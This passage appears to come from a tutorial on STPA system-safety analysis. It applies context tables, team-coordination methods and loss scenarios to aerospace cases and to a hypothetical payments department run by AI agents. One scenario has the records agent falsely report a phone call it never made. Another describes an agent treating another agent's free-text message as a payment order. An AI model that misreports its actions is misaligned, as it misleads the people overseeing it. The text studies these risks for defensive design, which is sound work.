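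| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Hazardous [H-5] |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Safe |
| 5 | No | No | No | Hazardous [H-1] |
| 6 | No | No | Yes | Hazardous [H-1] |
| 7 | No | Yes | No | Hazardous [H-1, H-5] |
| 8 | No | Yes | Yes | Hazardous [H-1] |

H-5 is new. In context 3 the agent pays a large invoice that no person has checked, which is plainly undesirable, yet none of the department's four hazards covers it. Leveson and Thomas advise that an unsafe control action with no matching hazard may mean that a hazard is missing, so the analysts go back to step one and add it:

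- H-5: The department releases money that it does not owe. [L-1]

Contexts 1 and 2 are safe only if the coordinating agent's own check is good enough for small invoices. The company assumed this when it set the limit, and the analysts should write that assumption down. If the finance manager does not accept it, the table needs a fourth variable for whether the invoice is valid, and grows to 16 rows.

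The five hazardous rows reduce to one condition. With V for verified, L for above the limit and A for approved, releasing the money is hazardous when

not V, or (L and not A).

Context 8 deserves attention because the payment looks legitimate. A person has approved it, but nobody has checked the account it is going to.

Thomas uses a separate table for withholding an action, since the dangerous contexts are usually different. If a valid invoice has passed its due date, withholding the money leads to H-2 in all eight contexts. In contexts 1, 2 and 4, the agent should pay. In the other five, paying and not paying are both hazardous. The finance manager has already decided that paying the right account takes priority over paying on time, and the agent can follow the same rule when an approval is missing, but the supplier still goes unpaid. The payments agent cannot avoid both hazards by itself,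 so somebody else has to verify the details or approve the payment before the due date.

With *k* yes/no variables there are 2^*k* contexts, so ten variables give 1,024. Thomas describes several ways to handle this many contexts, including starting with broad variables and splitting them later, simplifying the logic, and writing rules that fill in many rows at once. The rule "Any release to unverified details is hazardous" fills in half of the table above. Later researchers have built software methods on the same idea. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) uses a context table for each control action and adds types for actions that come too early or too late, last too long or stop too soon. *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (2016) uses STPA results to produce software tests. A program can list the rows, but someone who knows the department still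 has to supply the rules for deciding which are hazardous.

### When every controller follows its instructions

On Monday morning the reviewer approves a payment of 40,000 euros to Meyer GmbH. The invoice is genuine, and the register holds Meyer's real account number, marked as verified. The coordinating agent then reads a forged letter saying that Meyer has changed banks, and tells the records agent to update the account.

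The written procedure does not specify when to enter the new number. The records agent enters it straight away, leaving the old "verified" mark on the entry, and starts trying to phone Meyer. A minute later the payments agent, which has been told to pay, finds an approved payment and an account marked as verified, and releases the money to the fraudster.

This is context 8, so the context table did identify the danger. But the table led only to a constraint on the payments agent, which had tried to follow it. The reviewer's approval was correct when given. The records agent released no money, and entering a new account number is an ordinary part of its job. An analyst who made a separate table for each controller could easily mark all three actions as safe in the contexts their controllers could see.

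The table treats "details verified" as a fact about the surroundings, but in this department another controller can change it at any moment. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) gives a similar example from aviation. Software that directs a fleet of uncrewed aircraft revises its proposed course of action so often that the human operator is always in the middle of reviewing a proposal. The operator then approves one too late, when it no longer suits the mission.

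An analyst using ordinary STPA might still discover the problem with Meyer's account in step four, while asking why the payments agent would pay an unverified account. Leveson and Thomas recognise that controllers who share a process may make wrong assumptions about one another, and leave this to the later steps. Kopeikin and colleagues complain that STPA gives too little guidance for finding such interactions systematically. A good analyst might find this one by thinking hard in a department with three agents, but would be much less likely to find it in a department with thirty.

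### Describing a team of controllers

Kopeikin's MIT doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024), extends STPA to teams in a method called STPA-Teaming. The method builds on a framework he developed with Leveson and NASA's Natasha Neogi, which uses seven dimensions to describe how a team is put together.

| Dimension | Possible values | In the payments department |
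|---|---|---|
| Types of controllers | Human and human, human and machine, machine and machine | All three |
| Hierarchical structure | Supervisory, peer or a mix | A mix: the coordinating agent directs the other two agents, which are peers |
| Connectivity | Global, local or disconnected | Local: the reviewer and the records agent have no link |
| Information exchange | Active (messages), passive (observation) or none (prediction) | Mostly messages, but the payments agent sees the records agent's work only in the register |
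| Roles and responsibilities | Prescribed, dynamic or ad hoc | Prescribed |
| Developmental origins | Designed together or meeting in the field | Designed together |
| Behavioural intent | Cooperative, mixed or adversarial | Cooperative; the fraudster is outside the boundary |

The dimensions describe a team's structure, which affects how its members interact. For the interactions themselves, the framework has nine "collaborative dynamics". In plain terms they are:

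1. Lateral coordination: controllers exchange information or settle who does what, without one commanding the other.
2. Mutually closing control loops: controllers complete a loop between them, for example when one acts and another observes the result.
3. Cognitive alignment: controllers keep their beliefs about the process, and about each other, consistent.
4. Shared authority: two or more controllers have power over the same process at the same time.
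5. Transfer of authority: one controller hands over an action or a task to another.
6. Dynamic authority: the actions that a controller may take change as circumstances change.
7. Dynamic hierarchy: the question of who supervises whom gets a different answer at different times.
8. Dynamic membership: controllers join or leave the team while it is working.
9. Dynamic connectivity: links between controllers appear, disappear or change.

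In the payments department, the finance manager and the coordinating agent both have authority over the payments agent. When the reviewer goes on holiday, somebody else takes over the approvals. If the company starts a second payments agent to handle month-end invoices, the team's membership changes. Of these three arrangements, a diagram drawn on an ordinary day would show only the shared authority.

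Kopeikin next puts the dynamics into the control structure, so that the analyst has to consider them. In the generic diagram that he and his colleagues use, each controller has a model of its collaborators as well as of the process it controls. The payments agent's model needs to include whether the records agent is halfway through changing an account number, but nothing in the department provides that information.

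### Combinations of giving and withholding

An unsafe combination of control actions is a set of actions by two or more controllers that together lead to a hazard. STPA-Teaming adapts the four types of unsafe control action to these combinations, beginning with which actions the controllers give and which they withhold.

If a team has *n* controllers and each can give *m* different actions, there are 2^(*nm*) possible combinations, because each controller either gives or withholds each action. Two controllers with two actions each have 2⁴ = 16 combinations, three controllers with two actions each have 2⁶ = 64, and five controllers with four actions each have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. The analyst also has to consider the contexts in which each combination would be dangerous.

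Real controllers often have different powers, and then the exponent is the total number of actions, counting each action once for every controller that can give it. In the Meyer case, the reviewer can approve the payment, the records agent can enter the new number, and the payments agent can release the money. These three choices give eight combinations. Assume that the invoice is valid and above the limit, the old account is verified, and nobody has confirmed the new one.

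Four of the eight combinations contain no release, so the worst that can follow is a late payment. [H-2] Releasing the money without approval is hazardous whether or not the records agent has entered the new number. [H-5, and H-1 if it has] Approving and releasing, with no change to the account, is how the department pays a large invoice on a normal day. If the records agent enters the new number as well, the same approval and release can send the money to a fraudster. [H-1]

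The word "can" is needed because the outcome depends on the order in which the agents act. If the payments agent had released the money before the records agent changed the entry, the money would have gone to Meyer.

### Combinations of starting and ending

For timing and duration, Kopeikin and colleagues compare when two actions start and end. Pairing the start or end of one action with the start or end of the other gives four pairs, and either moment in a pair can come first, so there are eight orderings.

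To use them, the analyst must decide when each action starts and ends. Here the change of details starts when the records agent enters the new number. It ends when the supplier confirms the number and the agent marks it as verified, or when the supplier denies the change and the agent restores the old number. The release starts when the payments agent reads the account number and ends when the bank confirms the transfer.

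| Ordering | Can money go to unverified details? |
|---|---|
| 1. Change starts before release starts | Yes, if the change has not ended |
| 2. Change starts before release ends | Yes, if the release started during the change |
| 3. Change ends before release starts | No |
| 4. Change ends before release ends | Yes, if the release started during the change |
| 5. Release starts before change starts | No, the agent has read the old number |
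| 6. Release starts before change ends | Yes, if the change had already started |
| 7. Release ends before change starts | No |
| 8. Release ends before change ends | Yes, if the release started during the change |

Five of the orderings allow the hazard, but none of them is enough to cause it. The dangerous pattern is ordering 1 together with ordering 6, when the release starts after the change has started and before it has ended. The analyst can write this as a single entry:

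- UCCA-1: The payments agent starts a release to a supplier after the records agent has started to change that supplier's bank details and before the change has ended. [H-1]

The matching constraint is that nobody may start a release to a supplier while a change to that supplier's details is open. Unlike the constraint from UCA-2, it involves both agents, because the payments agent can follow it only if the records agent makes the open change visible.

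The result depends on the definitions. If the payments agent read the account number a second time, just before sending the transfer, then ordering 5 would be dangerous too. And "no" in the table means only that H-1 does not occur. If Meyer really had changed banks and closed its old account, a release under ordering 5 or 7 would bounce, and Meyer might not get its money on time. [H-2]

Adding the reviewer's approval makes three pairs of actions and 24 orderings. Most will be harmless. In one of the more interesting orderings, the reviewer finishes approving the payment before the change to the bank details starts, so the approval still stands after the details have changed. The request the reviewer sees contains no account number, so approving "40,000 euros to Meyer GmbH" approves payment to whatever account the register later holds.

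### Keeping the number of combinations manageable

A million rows are too many for people to read, so Kopeikin's procedure automates part of the search and uses an algorithm based on abstraction, which leaves out detail to reduce the number of cases.

Abstraction reduces the number of combinations the analyst has to examine. For the team of five controllers with four actions, the analyst could begin by asking only whether anybody on the team gives each action, not who gives it. That leaves 2⁴ = 16 rows. If a row is harmless no matter who acts, the analyst can drop it and all the detailed combinations it covers.

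The saving varies between rows, however. The row in which nobody gives any action stands for just one detailed combination. A row in which somebody gives one action and nobody gives the other three stands for 31, since any group of one or more of the five controllers could be giving it (2⁵ − 1 = 31). The row in which each action is given by at least one controller stands for 31⁴ = 923,521, or 88 per cent of the total. If that row looks dangerous, the analyst needs an intermediate level of detail. One option is to record whether none, exactly one or more than one of the controllers gives each action, which makes 3⁴ = 81 rows for the whole team.

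Any such shortcut works best when the controllers are interchangeable, like several identical drones. A reviewer and a payments agent are not interchangeable, and treating both as "somebody on the team" would hide whether a person approved a payment or the agent approved its own.

Kopeikin's procedure is also meant to find four kinds of trouble with authority, which the payments department can illustrate:

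- A gap, where no controller gives an action that is needed. The reviewer is away, nobody else may approve large payments, and invoices pass their due dates. [H-2]
- An overlap, where more than one controller gives the same action. The company has started a second payments agent for month-end, and both agents pay the same invoice. [H-5]
- A transfer that goes wrong. The reviewer refuses a payment just before handing over to a deputy, and the deputy, who has not heard about the refusal, approves it. [H-5]
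- A mismatch, where controllers have different ideas of who may do what. The finance manager lowers the limit to 5,000 euros and tells the reviewer, but the payments agent still has the old limit and releases 8,000 euros without approval. [H-5]

Gaps and overlaps are fairly easy to see in a table of who gives and who withholds each action. A bad transfer is easier to find among the orderings, because it depends on what happened just before and after the handover. Mismatches are harder to spot, because each controller's behaviour looks correct under its own rule. In the last example, the payments agent would pass any test written for the old limit.

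### Use in aerospace

Before the full method existed, Kopeikin and colleagues tried the framework on 101 interactions between controllers, collected from the aerospace literature. They covered human teams, people working with machines, and groups of machines, and separated systems already in use from proposed ones. The examples range from drone light shows and formation flying to swarms of uncrewed aircraft and ground stations that would assist an airline's single pilot. They classified each interaction on the seven dimensions and recorded which of the nine dynamics it had. One entry is the interaction between the collision-avoidance systems of two aircraft, where each system also has a flight crew and an air traffic controller above it in the control hierarchy.

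They concluded that designers are already building these dynamics into their systems and that, in the sample, systems not yet in use had more complex interactions than those in service. On the structural dimensions, the planned machine systems resembled human teams more closely than the existing ones did in some respects and less closely in others.

Kopeikin and colleagues caution that the sample does not represent all systems. Planned systems probably also look more complex than those in service. A concept paper can describe aircraft that swap leaders in flight, but the version that reaches service may lack that feature because nobody could show it was safe. The survey is therefore better evidence of what designers want than of what people will soon be flying. Kopeikin and colleagues did find the nine dynamics in interactions that other people had designed, so the dynamics are not just categories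 invented for the method.

Kopeikin then applied STPA-Teaming to crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together, a system that already had a hazard analysis. He reports that it found causal factors the earlier analysis had missed. This is encouraging, but a second analysis of any system tends to find something new, especially when the analyst knows what kind of problem the first one was likely to miss. A fairer test would give two teams the same system and the same number of hours, with only one using STPA-Teaming, and compare how serious the additional findings were.

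In *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System*, another MIT student, Bishop (2024), applied the method to an early design for aircraft that would communicate by laser. A laser link needs a clear line of sight and precise pointing, so both aircraft have to coordinate to keep it working. Using both ordinary STPA and STPA-Teaming, Bishop looked for ways the link could be lost and found scenarios involving failed components, unsafe decisions by one controller, and poor coordination between several. Leveson supervised both theses, so the method still needs a trial by people who had no part in developing it.

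## Checking how controllers coordinate

The constraint from UCCA-1 is that no payment should be released while a change of bank details is open. It does not specify who should tell whom about the change, who has to wait, or who decides what to do if waiting would make the payment late. The two agents cannot follow the constraint until somebody settles those questions.

Kip Johnson's *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* (2017), a doctoral thesis that Leveson supervised at MIT, adds steps to both STAMP methods so that analysts can examine such arrangements. Analysts use STPA-Coordination to look for ways that poor coordination could lead to a hazard, and CAST-Coordination to look for the part it played in an accident. To guide the search, Johnson supplies four cases of flawed coordination and nine coordination elements to check wherever controllers work together, such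 as who has authority and what each side can predict about the other. Kopeikin's nine dynamics are kinds of interaction, such as a handover or shared authority, so an analyst could use them to find interactions and then use Johnson's elements to examine each one.

### When controllers need to coordinate

Johnson starts from the idea that safety depends partly on coordination wherever controllers' decisions depend on each other. For any two controllers, the analyst can ask whether either would act differently if it knew what the other was doing. The payments agent would have held Meyer's 40,000 euros if it had known that the account number had changed a minute earlier. Two payments agents paying different suppliers can normally ignore each other, but not when the company's account is so low that one payment uses up the money for the other.

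The department's five controllers make ten pairs (5 × 4 / 2), and a department with thirty would have 435. The analyst has to test a pair in several situations before dropping it, because two controllers that don't need to coordinate in one situation may need to in another. For example, the finance manager can halt payments for a bank holiday without telling the records agent, which can go on editing the register. But if the manager halts payments because forged letters are arriving, the records agent needs to stop editing too.

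Skipping pairs saves a lot of work. In *Safety-driven Concept Development using System Theoretic Process Analysis Extended for Coordination*, Matarazzo (2025) applied the method to one vertical relationship (between a higher and a lower level of control) in an autonomous space system from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, which produced 139 design constraints. At that rate, the ten pairs in the payments department would produce 1,390. The rate probably doesn't carry over to an office, but even a tenth as many would be a lot for one finance manager to enforce.

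Coordination is also different from communication, a point of Johnson's that Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML*, repeat. The department's agents exchange messages all day, and none of those messages stopped the payment to the fraudster. The department could also coordinate without any messages. If the records agent changed bank details only after the day's payments had gone out, and completed or reversed every change before the next morning's, UCCA-1 could not occur. (Suppliers would have to answer the phone in the evening.)

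### Questioning the payments department

*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026), a study of Norwegian drone operators, names five of Johnson's nine elements: authority, communication, feedback, predictability and common understanding. In the payments department, each suggests a question about what happens when a supplier's bank details change after the reviewer has approved a payment.

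| Element | Question | Answer at present |
|---|---|---|
| Authority: who may decide what | Who may change the account that an approved payment goes to? | The records agent, by editing the register |
| Communication: who tells whom, and when | Who hears about the change before the money leaves? | Nobody, unless the coordinating agent passes it on |
| Feedback: what a controller learns about the effects of its actions | How would the records agent learn that its edit had redirected a payment? | It would not; it sees only the supplier's reply and the edited entry |
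| Predictability: whether each controller can foresee what the other will do | How long will the change stay open? | Nobody can say; it depends on when the supplier answers |
| Common understanding: whether controllers mean the same thing | What does "verified" refer to? | The last number somebody checked, or the number now on file |

The records agent has no authority to release money or approve a payment, but it can decide where an approved payment goes by editing the supplier's entry. This will probably surprise the finance manager, because nobody meant to give the agent that power.

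The company could deal with this in at least three ways. It could forbid changes to a supplier's details while an approved payment is waiting, but a payment to an account the supplier has really closed would then bounce. It could make the payments agent wait until the records agent has confirmed the change, which risks paying late. Or it could attach each approval to a particular account number, so the approval lapses when the number changes and the payment goes back to the reviewer. The second and third options fit the finance manager's rule better, because it puts paying the right account ahead of paying on time. The third also lets the reviewer judge the bank details, but only if the request includes the account number and shows whether anyone has verified it. It would also lengthen the month-end queue, which is already long.

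The confusion over "verified" is easier to fix. If the register attached the mark to the account number instead of the supplier's entry, and cleared it after every edit, the payments agent would see that the new details were unverified. In the Meyer case, this would have stopped the release without any agent having to send an extra message, provided the payments agent followed its existing constraint.

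It is better to notify the reviewer only when a change to the register affects a payment that the reviewer has approved and the department has not yet sent. If the reviewer got a notice of every edit, including corrected postcodes, the one that mattered would be easy to miss, so analysts should not expect to fix every gap by telling more people.

### The Patriot accidents of 2003

Johnson tried CAST-Coordination on a case in which American air defences attacked friendly aircraft. According to StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2004), a short news item, Patriot anti-aircraft missiles shot down two coalition aircraft in Iraq in 2003 and nearly brought down a third. The aircraft carried electronic devices that should have identified them as friendly, but the identification did not work, and the Patriot software could not tell a returning aircraft from an incoming missile. The batteries were firing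 automatically because a missile would arrive before a person could decide whether to fire.

An investigator using CAST starts from the constraint that the defences failed to keep, which here is that a battery must not fire on a friendly aircraft. This takes the investigation further than a search for a broken part, which could stop at the identification equipment. The investigator then draws the control structure as it was on the day and asks what each controller was responsible for, what it believed, and why its actions seemed reasonable at the time. Automatic firing, for example, was a reasonable response to missiles. The investigator would ask who had considered its effect on returning aircraft, and what that person expected to protect them.

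An analyst should also ask about coordination. The pilots knew that they were returning to base, but did anyone tell the battery's crew when and where to expect them, and could the crew have used that information in automatic mode? If the electronic signal was the only link between an aircraft and a battery, one fault would be enough to leave them acting without coordination.

Johnson compared the results of CAST-Coordination with the official government reports on a friendly-fire accident from that campaign. The thesis concludes that the method helped identify what contributed to the accident and produce recommendations.

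Comparing the method with ordinary CAST would be more informative. An investigator who starts from control structures will probably find things that an official inquiry missed, even without the added coordination steps, so Johnson's comparison can't separate what those steps contribute from what STAMP already contributes. A closer comparison is possible because McCarthy, in another MIT thesis, used STAMP to analyse the accident of 22 March 2003 between a Patriot battery and a British Tornado. Accident studies also have the advantage of hindsight. A method designed to look for coordination failures was likely to find one in this case, because everyone already knew that the battery and the aircraft had failed to coordinate.

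### Trials on aircraft and drones

Johnson's other case study avoids the problem of hindsight. In it, Johnson applied STPA-Coordination to the introduction of uncrewed aircraft into military and civil flight operations, and compared the results with an official functional hazard analysis and its requirements. (A functional hazard analysis lists a system's functions and the consequences of each one failing.) STPA-Coordination gave additional insight into hazardous coordination scenarios and produced further recommendations. This comparison, too, leaves out ordinary STPA. It would also be useful to know what the official analysis found that STPA-Coordination missed, since a method that focuses on relationships could easily overlook a physical defect such as a weak wing joint.

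Later work has mostly been about whether engineers can fit the method into their existing routines. Pennington, Johnson and colleagues' 2024 presentation shows how to enter an analysis into SysML, a standard language for modelling systems, using a safety-analysis extension. Their example was a "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that flies alongside a crewed one, and the modelling took 54 hours. They noticed a possible learning effect between the first two steps and a greater need for creativity and system knowledge in the later ones. Software can therefore keep track of the links between losses, control actions and scenarios, but people still have to think of the scenarios.

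In *Model-Based Approach to Support Safety Driven Design and Satisfy MIL-STD-882E Requirements*, Shea (2025) was the first to map STPA-Coordination to the US military's system safety standard, during the purchase of a small drone system. Shea followed the analysis from the preliminary design review to the critical design review, and surveyed experts on using the model as the main way to communicate safety information. Such a mapping matters to a contractor who has to satisfy the standard and has no budget for a second, unofficial analysis.

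*Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) is the main published application of the method to teams of people and autonomous machines. Stensrud and colleagues cite it as showing that the method can model complex interactions between people and AI agents, including in air combat. However, modelling an interaction well does not guarantee that the method will find more hazards than one that takes less work.

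Much of this work comes from a small group of people. Johnson co-authored both Pennington papers and supervised Matarazzo's thesis. The Norwegian drone study is useful because other people, at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, tried the method.

### Three drones and too many alerts

The Norwegian researchers studied a five-day certification course for operators of Valkyrie, a system of small drones that can search, track and land largely by themselves. The course had a day and a half of classroom teaching, a day in a simulator, and two and a half days of flying. Operators managed up to three drones and alternated between two jobs. The mission operator assigned tasks and monitored what the drones found, while the vehicle operator looked after launches, landings and batteries. The researchers collected voice logs, system messages, observers' notes and debriefings, and used STPA-Coordination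 to analyse what had gone wrong.

Operators sometimes could not tell whether a message was a command or a remark from a colleague, particularly when they were swapping jobs. This delayed tasks and left people with different expectations. For example, "Drone 2 needs to land" might be an order from one operator and information from the other, and after a swap both had to remember which meaning now applied.

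Voice alerts caused a second problem. Announcements such as "new detection" worked well until several drones were triggering them, and then operators missed cues or reacted late. Third, operators were unsure which sensor the drones would prioritise and whether a task would continue after an interruption. The automatic fallback procedures had worked reliably when a drone lost its link or ran low on battery, so the problem was what operators expected rather than how the drones behaved.

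Stensrud and colleagues recommend that the interface show each task's status and who has the authority to command, that it filter and rank alerts, and that training include more realistic scenarios. These proposals are sensible, but an experienced instructor listening to the voice logs might have made most of them without STPA-Coordination. There is no way to tell from the study, because nobody analysed the same sessions by another method.

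The evidence is also very thin. The results come from two sessions, both on 1 February 2024, and strong gusts interrupted the first. The paper does not give the number of operators. It reports breakdowns in all nine elements, but one hazard often involved several of them at once, so these are not nine separate findings. The paper concludes that the resulting constraints and training "directly improved" operators' predictability and clarity about authority, yet the results describe proposals, with no measurements before and after anyone adopted them. The study does show that people outside Johnson's circle can apply the method to a real course and get usable recommendations from it. Testing whether those recommendations make drone operations safer would require comparing crews trained with and without them.

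### Teams of language-model agents

Johnson wrote years before companies began giving language-model agents work like that of the payments department. The elements concern relationships between decision-makers, whether human or AI, so most of the questions still apply, but some of the remedies do not.

Confusion about authority is a good example. The Norwegian operators mistook colleagues' remarks for commands even though they knew one another's jobs, and an agent that reads free text can make the same mistake. The payments agent could take the records agent's "Please release the outstanding invoice" for an order. A clearer label on the screen may be enough for drone operators, but an agent could read the label and still do what the text asks. It is safer to have the payments agent's software accept orders to pay only through a channel that the records agent cannot write to, so that the wording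 of the records agent's messages matters much less.

Predictability is harder to maintain. People on a five-day course learn one another's habits, which rarely change suddenly. But when the vendor updates the model behind the department's agents, all three may start behaving differently at once. An agent that used to enter a new account number after the phone call might start entering it before. The procedure permits both, and the other controllers would get no warning. The company should therefore record any habit that the other controllers depend on and recheck it after each update.

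When checking common understanding in a human team, the analyst mainly looks for members who hold different beliefs, but agents that run on the same model may agree too easily. Suppose the coordinating agent and the records agent both read the forged letter from Meyer and judge it genuine. The finance manager might take this for two opinions, when the same flaw in the model could have produced both. Human organisations can share a false belief too, as the people at Moerdijk did, but a company that adds a second agent as a check may not get the independence it wanted. The analyst should ask what separate evidence each agent has, such as a phone call to the number already on file rather than a second reading of the letter.

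More agents also send more messages. Operators with at most three drones missed cues, and a finance manager with thirty agents would do no better if every agent could raise an alert. Routing everything through the coordinating agent reduces the alerts, but then the manager sees only what that agent passes on. The company can limit this risk by sending a few kinds of event straight to the manager, such as a failed halt or a payment to an account that has just changed.

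Analysts could test how well the nine elements fit failures in teams of agents by using records of tasks those teams got wrong. Two people would separately assign each failure to one or more of the elements, or to none. If they often disagreed, the definitions would need to be more precise. If they assigned a large share of the failures to none, that would mean most of the failures had causes other than coordination.

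Some failures would certainly end up in that pile. Suppose the records agent reports that it phoned Meyer when it made no call. It had the authority to call, it sent its report to the right place at the right time, and both agents understood "confirmed" in the same way. Better coordination could limit the damage, for instance by having the coordinating agent check the phone system's log, but the analyst would still need to find out why the records agent made a false report.

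## Tracing causes and setting requirements

In step four, analysts write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action would occur or why a safe one would have no effect. One scenario might explain why the records agent would report a phone call it never made. Analysts then turn these scenarios into requirements.

Leveson and Thomas say the most common mistake is to list single causes, such as "loss of power". A list hides how causes combine, and it repeats the FMEA format of one failed part per row. Instead of listing "late warning" as a cause, for example, an analyst could describe a scenario in which the bank emails a query about a transfer, the finance manager is in a meeting until three, and the payments agent pays the same account twice more before anyone reads the email.

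### Four questions about one missing order

Step three gives the payments department another entry:

- UCA-5: The finance manager does not order a halt when the department is releasing money to unverified bank details. [H-1]

Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, starts from four short scenarios with fixed wording. For UCA-5 they are:

| Question | Opening scenario |
|---|---|
| Did the controller decide wrongly on correct information? | The manager's information shows that money is going to unverified details, and the manager does not order a halt. |
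| Was the controller misinformed? | Money is going to unverified details, and the manager's information does not show it. |
| Did the order fail to arrive? | The manager orders a halt, and the payments agent does not receive it. |
| Did the order have no effect? | The payments agent receives the order, and the money keeps going out. |

In the last two rows, the manager does the right thing but the hazard still occurs, so an analyst who looked only for causes of UCA-5 would miss both scenarios.

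The manager might wrongly decide not to halt payments because it is the last day of the month and a halt would make dozens of suppliers' payments late. The manager has a rule that paying the right account comes first, but may not think one doubtful transfer justifies stopping all payments.

Misinformation is more likely, because the manager relies on a weekly summary from the coordinating agent. If the agent counts a payment as safe whenever it is marked "verified" in the register, the summary will list the payment to the fraudster as safe. Even an accurate summary could arrive a week late.

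The order might not arrive because the payments agent reads new messages only after finishing a batch. Or it might arrive and have no effect, because the bank has already accepted a file of payments for that afternoon. A second payments agent, started for month-end, might carry on because nobody told it to stop.

The wording changes when the controller gives the unsafe action, as in UCA-2, where the payments agent releases money to unverified details. For the third question, the analyst supposes that the agent does not release the money but the bank receives a payment order anyway, perhaps because the software resent an old one after a lost connection. For the fourth, the analyst supposes that the bank receives no order but the money still leaves, perhaps through a standing order set up years ago.

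### What the formal method adds

The 2018 handbook already covers the same material as the four questions under two headings, why unsafe control actions occur and why actions are not carried out properly, with long lists of possible causes under each. But analysts complained to Thomas that finding scenarios felt ad hoc compared with step three.

In the formal method, analysts write the four opening scenarios and look for solutions before going into detail. For example, a separate program that refused every payment to an unconfirmed account would deal with much of UCA-5 whatever the manager did, so the analysts could spend less time on reasons for ignoring an email. If they find no adequate solution, they refine the scenario and try again.

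Analysts can refine a scenario by asking people who know the system, which took under 15 minutes on one real project. A more rigorous method is to examine each part of the controller: its responsibilities, decision rule, beliefs, how it updates those beliefs, its current mode, and the other information it receives. When asking why a controller made a decision, the analyst stops at the information that would have led to it. The question about misinformation covers where that information came from, so the analyst does not trace the same cause twice.

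The most useful addition is a way to find causes that involve no failure. Thomas demonstrates it with the Mars Polar Lander. Suppose the touchdown sensor is working as specified but reports a landing while the lander is still in the air. The leg must then be vibrating above the sensor's threshold, so the analyst asks the engineers what could shake a leg that hard during the descent. Their answers would include the legs unfolding and the parachute opening. If the analyst had instead asked whether the sensor could be wrong, the engineers would probably have given a failure rate.

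The same reasoning applies to the supplier register, which shows "verified" beside the fraudster's account number. The analyst supposes that the register is working as specified and asks how the mark could be there when nobody has confirmed the number. It might be left over from the old number, as in the Meyer case. The records agent might have checked the change by writing to the address on the forged letter. Or the IT team might have marked every entry as verified when it moved the register from an older system. That cause would have nothing to do with AI, and it would put every supplier's entry in doubt.

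Thomas lists 14 projects that used the method, in fields from nuclear power to online software, and reports that in every one it found critical scenarios that people had previously overlooked. Some were flaws in aircraft control systems that had already passed certification. This is a good record, but he developed the method and took part in several of the projects. He also does not report how much time the projects took or what the method missed. He says the method takes longer to teach and it is unclear whether it takes longer to use. Its fixed wording lets a reviewer see at once whether the analysts skipped one of the four questions, but not whether they thought of every cause under each question.

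### Why a person's mistake seemed right at the time

A scenario that ends with "the manager ignored the warning" is inadequate, because the only remedy that follows from it is to tell the manager to pay attention. France's 2017 MIT thesis, *Engineering for humans*, extends STPA to help analysts understand why an unsafe action can seem appropriate to the person taking it, which requires them to examine how that person formed and updated a process model.

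A companion tutorial, Thomas's *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (2024), sorts faulty updates into the same four types as unsafe control actions. The finance manager could have any of them:

- No update. When the company installed the agents, somebody told the manager that the records agent phones every supplier. The manager has had no reason to doubt it since.
- A wrong update. The bank's query says "payee mismatch", which last month meant a misspelt company name, and the manager assumes that it means the same again.
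- A late update. The manager reads the query after the meeting.
- An update that stops too soon. The manager orders a halt, takes it for granted that the halt worked, and stops looking.

Leveson and Thomas call the last assumption a common flaw, especially when no feedback shows whether an action succeeded. The department lacks this feedback, because the manager gets no confirmation of a halt. Each of the four faults needs its own remedy. Clearer wording from the bank, for example, would help only with the second.

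France applied the extension to four versions of an automated parking system with different degrees of automation, and compared how each would affect the driver's behaviour. France and Thomas (2017), in *Engineering for Humans*, applied it to how pilots control an aircraft's pitch when recovering from a stall, using scenarios from the Air France 447 accident. These case studies show how to use the extension, but they are weaker evidence that it finds causes a good interviewer would miss. This is especially true of the Air France 447 study, because investigators had already explained that accident.

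Many analysts also lack training in human factors. Harrington's 2025 MIT thesis, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, offers a process for them and demonstrates it on over-the-counter laboratory tests in the United States. In a small office, the analysts can also ask the manager to explain what each of the last few warnings seemed to mean.

### A plan that changes faster than anyone can review it

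Sometimes neither the person nor the machine does anything that looks like a mistake. In *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues (2021) analysed a system in which software plans the movements of several drones and one operator approves or rejects each plan. (The lead author is Elias Johnson, not the Kip Johnson who developed STPA-Coordination.) Earlier studies cited in the paper put the limit for one operator at four or five drones under direct control and about 12 under supervision.

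Three scenarios could lead the operator to approve a plan too late. A plan may become urgent after the software has sent it, with nothing to alert the operator. The situation may change between the approval and the flight. Or the operator may be stuck in the endless cycle of reviews that Kopeikin and colleagues describe.

In the last scenario, suppose a careful review takes four minutes and the software sends a revised plan every three. The operator will never finish reviewing one plan before the next arrives, even if each revision is an improvement. A faster planner would make the problem worse. Johnson and colleagues therefore require that the system not enter a state where constant revisions prevent the operator from giving any input.

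The payments department could have the same problem if the coordinating agent put all the large invoices into one approval request and reissued it whenever another invoice arrived. The department could freeze the request once the reviewer opens it, but the approval would then rest on older information, and the facts would be more likely to have changed by the time the department pays. Freezing requests is safe only if an approval also lapses when the supplier's account number changes. For this reason, Johnson and colleagues say that analysts should re-examine every design change with STPA.

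The full analysis produced 130 scenarios, 65 design recommendations and 64 questions, such as which controller must make sure an approved plan is still suitable. It is normal to have this many questions about a system that exists only as a concept. The analysts should assign each question to a named person, because otherwise the designers will answer it without intending to.

### Counting the payments that leave before a halt

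"Too late" has to become a number before anyone can build or test a halt. Suppose the company writes a program that compares each completed payment with the records of confirmed accounts and alerts the finance manager when they do not match. The manager reads alerts every 30 minutes, takes 15 minutes to triage one (decide whether it is genuine) and needs 5 minutes to halt payments. In the worst case, the alert arrives just after the manager has looked:

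30 + 15 + 5 = 50 minutes = 3,000 seconds.

On a busy day the payments agent releases one payment every 20 seconds, so it releases 150 in the 3,000 seconds before the halt works. STPA uses this worst case, in which an alert waits 30 minutes. An alert that arrives at a random moment waits 15 minutes on average, which lowers the average to 105 payments.

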